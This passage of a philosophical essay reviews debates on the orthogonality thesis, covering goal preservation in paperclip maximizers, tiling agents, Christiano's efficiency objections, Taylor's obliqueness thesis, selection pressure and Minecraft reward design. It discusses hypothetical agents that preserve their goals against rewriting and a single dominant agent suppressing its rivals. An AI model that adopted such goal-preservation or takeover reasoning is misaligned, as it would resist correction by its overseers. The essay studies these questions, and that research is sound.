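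The replies have come mainly from LessWrong, where Southan defended the paper in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic adapted an example from it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that means-rationality doesn't forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in neglecting a necessary means, whether or not the failure comes later. The critic's position is more convincing if having a goal includes caring now about whether it is achieved. Southan accepts that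 the dispute is partly about what it is to have a goal.

Even if Southan and colleagues are right that an agent is permitted to drop a goal, it doesn't follow that the agent is under any pressure to drop it. Whether it is depends on how it scores its future. Suppose a maximizer makes 10 paperclips today whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more tomorrow. If it rewrites itself tonight to want cakes, it will bake 30 cakes tomorrow and make no paperclips.

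| How the agent scores the two days | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's goal, on both days | 20 | 10 | Keep |
| By today's goal, counting today only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| By whichever goal it has on each day | 20 | 40 | Switch |

The short-sighted agent in the middle row is permitted to switch goals but has no reason to. Only the agent in the bottom row is under any pressure to switch, and that pressure is towards goals that are easy to satisfy, which need not be kind. A commenter suggested that the timing argument applies only to short-sighted agents. Southan replied that the argument isn't a prediction about what any agent will do, and that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, though never required.

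The weak thesis needs only one design that keeps its goal, and the agent in the top row is one. A designer could also stop the short-sighted agent from drifting by adding a rule for ties. The agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has such a rule. It modifies itself only if it expects a strict increase in value, and the paper derives from this that the agent will not choose to change its utility function.

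Reflective stability has exceptions, because even a far-sighted maximizer can have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy a paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it can find, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. On the two standard theories of rational choice, the maximizer accepts because the bargain yields more paperclips. Similar pressure could lead an agent to abandon any goal, including a benevolent one, so the example doesn't support inevitabilism.

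Geraschenko found a more serious limit, which is that an agent may try to preserve its goals without being able to become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. For example, an agent with circular preferences might preserve them and keep paying to swap one fruit for another. Gandhi's refusal therefore shows why a capable maximizer would want to remain one, but it assumes that a capable maximizer can exist.

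### Designs that accept any goal

The strongest evidence that such agents are possible comes from explicit designs. The simplest agent calculates the expected utility E[U | π] of every policy π and follows the policy with the highest value. U can be any utility function for which a best policy exists. The agent would have to be larger than its environment and have more computing power than any real machine, but it is a clear counterexample to claims about what every possible mind must want. Users can choose the utility function in this design, but nobody has an equally effective design in which they can choose the answer to 2 + 2.

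Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, originally maximised only a reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to any continuous utility function and proved that an optimal policy exists. "Continuous" means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of the agent's history nearly fixes the final score. This condition excludes some odd goals, such as pressing a button eventually but as late as possible. An agent with that goal has no best plan, because it could always do better by waiting another day. The extended agent's utility function still scores its history of actions and observations, not the paperclips themselves, which is a limitation similar to AIXI-tl's.

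The simplest designs can't modify themselves, so they don't rule out the possibility that self-modifying agents would all end up with the same goal and outcompete the rest. Researchers study this possibility by looking for "tiling agents", whose properties persist from each version to the next. According to Yudkowsky, the most recent agents as of early 2017 could reason about themselves, stay stable and cope with uncertainty about mathematics, and they still accepted any utility function. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If they took exactly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps for propositions of size n, they would need about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

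Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will come to value sapient life must claim that the algorithm can become efficient when it serves sapient life but never when it serves paperclips. Nothing in the designs suggests such a difference, so this is a strong reply to inevitabilism. The designs are excellent evidence for the weak thesis if "can exist" means mathematical possibility. If it means that a physical machine could run the agent, they don't support the thesis, because 10³⁰⁸ steps are far too many. They are much weaker evidence for the strong thesis, because they don't show that an efficient version exists for any goal, or that it would be equally efficient for all goals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised much the same objection on Arbital.

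Progress since then has been slow. The early agents acted only on what they could prove, which made Löb's theorem an obstacle. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids this obstacle by using agents that reason in probabilities. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in.

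In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof works for any utility function. But Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could feasibly choose every action in a single computation.

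Their second version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can trap it in a worse outcome. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. Demski and colleagues first prove stability by assuming that such traps don't occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try weaker assumptions. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

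A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to drop logical omniscience, the assumption that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It replaces one of the 2025 assumptions with a weaker one that allows an error whose average shrinks to zero as the agent learns. That would be a step towards bounded agents, but occasional large errors can continue even as the average shrinks to zero, and one at the wrong moment might be enough to change an agent's goal. In *Coherent care*, Demski says he has had difficulty finding an achievable next step. His profile at MATS, a research training programme, describes a shift towards bounded models of when one learning system should trust another, with one system standing for human progress and the other for AI.

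*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves a result that limits what any such work can achieve. Consider an automatic check that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite of an agent. No check that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the present agent scores 0. Someone can write a candidate that runs the check on itself, then scores 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts a useless change or misses an improvement.

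The proof works for almost any way of scoring behaviour, so it is no more of a problem for paperclips than for human welfare. A maximizer could protect its goal by rejecting every rewrite it couldn't verify, but it would miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return if the agent tests a finite list of candidates for a limited time, but they then apply only to the score on those tests. They construct a series of rewrites in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. Goals that are easy to measure may be less prone to this drift than goals that are hard to measure. If so, bounded agents might find some goals harder to keep than others, which would count against the strong thesis.

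## Does an arbitrary goal make a realistic agent less efficient?

Designs with unlimited computing power can pursue almost any goal, but nobody could run them. Christiano (2015) asked on Arbital what happens to the thesis when resources are limited. Readers of the site could vote on how likely the thesis was to be true, and some, including Yudkowsky, had chosen 99%.

Christiano asked what "arbitrarily powerful" meant. If it covers a crude search on an enormous computer, the thesis implies nothing about how well an agent uses its resources. But any physical system probably has limited resources, so if "can exist" means "is physically possible", an arbitrarily powerful agent must also be very efficient. On that reading, he thought 99% was "clearly crazy". The reading also means that a large loss of efficiency would threaten the weak thesis as well as the strong one, because an agent with limited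 hardware can't keep adding more to make up for a serious defect.

### How efficient is efficient enough?

Yudkowsky replied that Orthogonality is true if there could be a paperclip maximizer about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the maximizer's efficiency must approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated.

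Suppose that holding the paperclip goal uses 1,000 units of computing, however large the agent is. An agent with 10,000 units would be 90% efficient, and one with a million units would be 99.9% efficient, so large agents would pass both Yudkowsky's test and Christiano's. Now suppose that holding the goal uses 3% of whatever computing the agent has. The agent would be 97% efficient at every size, which passes Yudkowsky's test but never Christiano's. Yudkowsky's test is therefore more lenient than the strong thesis as he words it, which allows no added difficulty and so rules out a permanent 3% loss.

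Christiano said he would call the thesis "very likely" if 50% efficiency were enough, but he thought 99% was much too high even then. He wouldn't go as high as 99% even for a version that ignored efficiency, because he found the argument from unbounded agents "a bit dicey" too.

### Three ways to lose efficiency

In his replies on Arbital, Christiano sketches three ways the thesis might fail. In one, some processes inside the agent are better at multiplying themselves than at serving its goal. (A large company has a similar problem if its departments care mainly about hiring more staff.) The agent must work constantly to keep these processes in check. Every competent agent may need to do some of this work, but an agent that only wanted to spread its own influence could do less, because it could let its character shift under competitive pressure.

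Another possibility is that the most useful algorithms work by optimizing sensory signals. An agent that wanted paperclips, and not just the sight of paperclips, would have to redirect these algorithms toward the outside world. If this took a constant fraction of its resources, its efficiency would never approach 100%. Christiano suspected that this might be the same problem as that of self-multiplying processes.

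Christiano also wondered whether behaviour has to carry information about the goal. Yudkowsky's agent can lay rails without thinking about paperclips, and Christiano thought the literal thesis requires arbitrarily large computations of this kind, mostly independent of the agent's goals. If behaviour above some level of organization must reflect the goal, complex goals will take slightly more work than simple ones. An agent could store a pointer to its goal instead, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals. A paid agent would have to do much of this extra work too, since it also has to remember what the alien will pay for, so this concern threatens the strong thesis less than the other two.

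Christiano offered these as possibilities, without evidence that any of them is real. He put more weight on the general point that nobody understands the subject well enough to be 99% sure.

The three failures favour goals that are simple, concern the agent's own senses or amount to spreading its influence, and none of them would make an AI kind. Human values are complicated and mostly concern the outside world, so Christiano considered them a much more likely exception to orthogonality than making paperclips. According to Arbital, he thought there was a significant probability that powerful bounded agents can stably hold only some tractable goals, which might not include human-friendly ones. Because of his doubts about orthogonality, he thought he might be more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the problem of controlling AI.

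### A race between two projects

Yudkowsky asked whether a 5% loss of efficiency would put an agent with human values at a serious disadvantage. Christiano called such a loss regrettable but not catastrophic, and explained why with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity is lognormal with a spread of a factor of two, so its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.69.

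The gap between the two logarithms then has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. If one project has handicap h, its chance of winning is Φ(ln(1 − h) / 0.98), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Handicap | ln(1 − h) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | −0.05 | 48% |
| 50% | −0.69 | 24% |
| 90% | −2.30 | 1% |

Luck outweighs a handicap of 5% but not one of 90%, though this depends on how much luck there is. If productivity varied by a factor of only 1.1, a 5% handicap would reduce the chance of winning a two-way race to about 35%. The handicap also matters more when there are more competitors. With ten projects and productivity varying by a factor of two, the handicapped project's chance falls from 10% to about 8.9%, a larger proportional loss than in a two-way race with the same variation.

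The model also assumes that the projects' luck is independent, that the winner takes everything and that nobody cooperates. Christiano expected even slight coordination to reduce the loss, which he guessed was tenths of a percent after accounting for his other views. He worried more about misjudging the size of the handicap, because people can easily persuade themselves that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is 0.0001% as effective. This was one reason he preferred the stricter standard.

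### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor rejects both the strong thesis and the opposite extreme, that all final goals converge as intelligence grows. Her obliqueness thesis is that goals tend to change with intelligence but need not all become the same. If orthogonality is an angle of 90 degrees, she guesses that the true angle is about 3 degrees, while a commenter on her essay guessed 60. She admits it is unclear what question she is answering with her number.

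Taylor reads the strong thesis to mean that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. She objects that some goals can reuse parts of the mind. Suppose that a mind takes a million bits to describe, and a goal about algebraic structures takes 1,000 bits by itself. If the mind already contains 800 bits of the necessary algebra, the agent takes 1,000,200 bits instead of 1,001,000. A paperclip goal that can't reuse any of the mind's code would add its full length.

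She is right that the sum fails in such cases. But reuse only makes some agents simpler than the sum predicts, and the strong thesis rules out only added complication. These reductions in complexity matter more for forecasting, Taylor's main interest, because shorter programs may be more likely to arise.

In her argument from bounded rationality, Taylor notes that perfect rationality takes far too much computing, so agents of low intelligence have inconsistent beliefs and preferences. More intelligent agents tend to be more consistent, because others can exploit inconsistencies such as circular preferences. She concludes that different values fit different levels of intelligence, which contradicts the strong thesis. She thinks the argument also puts the weak thesis in doubt, since badly inconsistent values limit how intelligent an agent can be.

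The argument restricts the form of an agent's preferences but hardly restricts their content. An agent can want paperclips as consistently as it can want cakes. Yudkowsky had already told Geraschenko that everything he wants to infer from orthogonality still follows if the thesis covers only agents without circular preferences.

Taylor's preferred model of a bounded thinker is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. If some of the statements are about how good outcomes are, the algorithm will revise its estimates of their value as it runs, so it has no separate component of fixed values. A commenter replied that the strong thesis already allows for this, because a goal that depends on a hard mathematical question is itself hard to achieve. That reply is good when the mathematics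 determines which action works best, but poor when further thought changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Still, showing that one design mixes beliefs with values doesn't show that every efficient design must.

Taylor also warns that minds with a naive division between beliefs and values tend to produce subprocesses that take over, much like the self-multiplying processes that worried Christiano. A commenter was confident that designers could build an immune system against these subprocesses. Neither Taylor nor the commenter estimates how much this defense would reduce an agent's efficiency, which the strong thesis depends on.

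### What happens to "paperclip"

Taylor has a more distinctive argument about ontology, the set of things and categories an agent uses to describe the world. Suppose a paperclip maximizer first models the world as a collection of solid objects, and U counts the ones that are paperclips. It then learns that objects are swarms of atoms with no sharp edges. Later it learns quantum physics, which has no list of objects, so U has nothing to count.

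The maximizer needs a translation, f, that turns a description s in the new physics into a description in terms of objects, so that it can score the world by U(f(s)). This is easy if the new physics only adds detail to the old, but Taylor points out that physics hasn't usually advanced that way. Relativity contradicts Newton's mechanics, so any translation between them has to distort one to fit the other. Many translations would give the same result for the paperclips in a desk drawer but different results for a microscopic paperclip that could never hold paper. The agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks that choosing that measure is more like having a preference than following a rule of reason.

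If she is right, greater intelligence changes an agent's ontology, which changes its goal. She considers this a problem for the strong thesis, and possibly for the weak one if some goals don't fit any realistic picture of the world. One of Geraschenko's examples was an agent that wants to maximize phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. But nobody could produce phlogiston for pay either, so the goal isn't tractable and the weak thesis doesn't cover it.

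One commenter replied to Taylor that the lack of a satisfactory method so far is only weak evidence that none exists. In a later discussion, another pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Someone else answered that gaining or losing a belief in God can greatly change people's goals. Another commenter asked readers to imagine trying in good faith to keep making diamonds as they became more intelligent. The commenter argued that they would have to decide what counted as a diamond, but would still do something very different with the universe from someone who had started with another goal.

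The work of translation also weakens the strong thesis less than it seems to, because nearly every agent with goals in the outside world would have to do it. People care about their families, for example, and "family" isn't a term in physics. An agent that cared only about a sensory signal might avoid most of this work, which is the kind of advantage Christiano had in mind. And an agent needs a translation only if its designers wrote its goal in terms of a mistaken ontology. The design space includes agents whose designers understood the physics and wrote the goal in its terms from the start.

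### Deciding what to ignore

Bounded agents have to ignore most of what they could think about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that values make this possible by marking what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would face about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, far too many to examine, and the real world is much less orderly than chess. The paper concludes that an agent that judged every step by its effect on a single goal would have too many possibilities to consider, while people and language models avoid this problem by relying on many learned values at once.

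Bounded agents need shortcuts, but the shortcuts can all serve one goal. A chess program estimates how promising a position is instead of examining every sequence of moves, and the estimate is useful only because it helps the program win. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn which facts tend to matter for making paperclips.

The post *orthogonality is expensive* argues that an agent built for one goal can gain efficiency by ignoring features of the world that don't affect that goal, whereas an architecture that has to work for every goal can't. This is a reason to doubt that the best designs will accept any goal a user chooses. But the strong thesis requires only that each tractable goal has some efficient agent, and a specialised paperclip maximizer could gain efficiency in the same way as any other specialist.

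### Competition between agents

In April 2026, a writer who uses the name lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land. The writer grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but denies that we should expect a self-improving intelligence to stay bound to a trivial goal it picked up in training.

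Lumpenspace argues that an arbitrary goal takes continual work to maintain. A paperclip maximizer must keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its ontology changes, go on valuing paperclips after it discovers that the goal was an accident, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. It must do this while competing with agents that value intelligence and power for their own sake and don't have this burden. Lumpenspace accepts that a maximizer can do science and gather resources as a means to paperclips, but argues that this doesn't settle which agents will win. In the essay's account, selection gradually turns useful means into ends, and intelligence is the most useful means.

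Small losses could matter in a long contest. Suppose a rival's resources double every year, while the maximizer's grow by a factor of only 1.9. If they start out equal, the maximizer will have about 8% as much as its rival after 50 years and 0.6% after 100. But the gap keeps widening only if the loss recurs. A maximizer that used resources just once to update its idea of a paperclip would stay behind by a fixed proportion.

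The rival, an agent that values intelligence, probably has a burden too, because it must decide what counts as intelligence as its ideas change. A commenter noted that there are endless different ways to become more intelligent. Others observed that thinking uses energy, so selection can favour simple things that multiply quickly, such as ants. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

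The essay's discussion of a single dominant agent is weaker. Lumpenspace acknowledges that an agent with a trivial goal might need to win only once, after which it could suppress its rivals, but argues that it would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds and still fell apart. But the dominant agent could value intelligence purely as a means to paperclips, as Yudkowsky's argument from instrumental convergence implies. Lumpenspace also finds it contradictory that an agent could conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an artifact of training. A commenter replies that the agent would notice and not care, just as people know that evolution gave them their values and still care about those values.

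Lumpenspace lists findings that would count against the essay:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets when their ontology changes.
- Self-modifying systems protect the goals they started with and don't drift towards expanding their options.
- Agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
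- A single dominant agent locks in a trivial goal before selection can act.

These are mostly tests of which goals tend to survive, and several commenters objected that Yudkowsky never made a claim about that. One wrote that some goals are obviously likelier than others to emerge from competition, but that both theses are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. This objection rebuts most of the argument from selection, which treats improbable goals as if they were impossible. The people Cooper criticised made the opposite mistake of treating the possible as probable. But the objection doesn't rebut the claim that an arbitrary goal makes an agent permanently less efficient. The strong thesis includes the claim that a paperclip maximizer need not be inefficient, so a permanent inefficiency that other goals avoid would count against the thesis even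 if the maximizer had no competitors. The essay asserts that such an inefficiency exists but doesn't measure it.

Yudkowsky intended to discuss selection himself, but the "Selection filters" heading on Arbital has only a to-do note under it. In the note, he distinguishes critics who misunderstand instrumental convergence from those with "more sophisticated concerns" about worlds with several powerful agents, but he doesn't answer either group.

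### Rewards in Minecraft

In a 2026 LessWrong comment, Taylor gave an example she considered more straightforward. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some of its results. Developers who want an agent to beat the video game Minecraft could reward it only for winning, but Taylor notes that this fails in practice. Agents do better when developers reward them for exploring and collecting resources, even though these aren't the developers' ultimate goals. She concludes that reinforcement learning is a non-orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions make more capable agents than others.

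Published work supports the example. A Minecraft player must obtain a series of other items before finding a diamond, and *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes doing this by naive random exploration as practically impossible. The competition therefore gave agents smaller rewards for the items along the way. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) used language models to write more detailed reward functions. An agent with only a sparse reward could not explore for diamonds properly, but agents with the designed rewards succeeded 35.1% of the time. This rose to 45.2% when language models also checked the reward code and revised it in response to failures.

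The idea is older than these experiments. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-designed internal reward can improve the performance of an agent with limited computing power. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, treat the choice of reward as an optimization problem, where the designer looks for the goal to give the agent that best serves the designer's own goal.

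The handicap isn't universal even within reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to bring a crystal into a target orientation. Some received feedback on every movement, while others received a sparse reward, losing one point per step and gaining 100 for reaching the target. The second group learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end of training. The difference is likely that an agent can reach the right orientation by chance but almost never finds a diamond that way.

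In Minecraft, the sparse reward fails because the agent hardly ever receives it and so has nothing to learn from. This makes it hard to train a capable agent, but the strong thesis is about how well a finished agent can think. An agent that already understood Minecraft and wanted only a diamond would explore to find one. Rentschler and Roberts's slot-machine model likewise explored without being rewarded for it.

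The Minecraft results show that one family of designs learns some goals badly. Like the limitation of AIXI-tl, this is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, which requires only one efficient design for each tractable goal. Taylor accepts that her example does not rule out an orthogonal architecture, but she suspects that almost all architectures, including the human brain, are not orthogonal.
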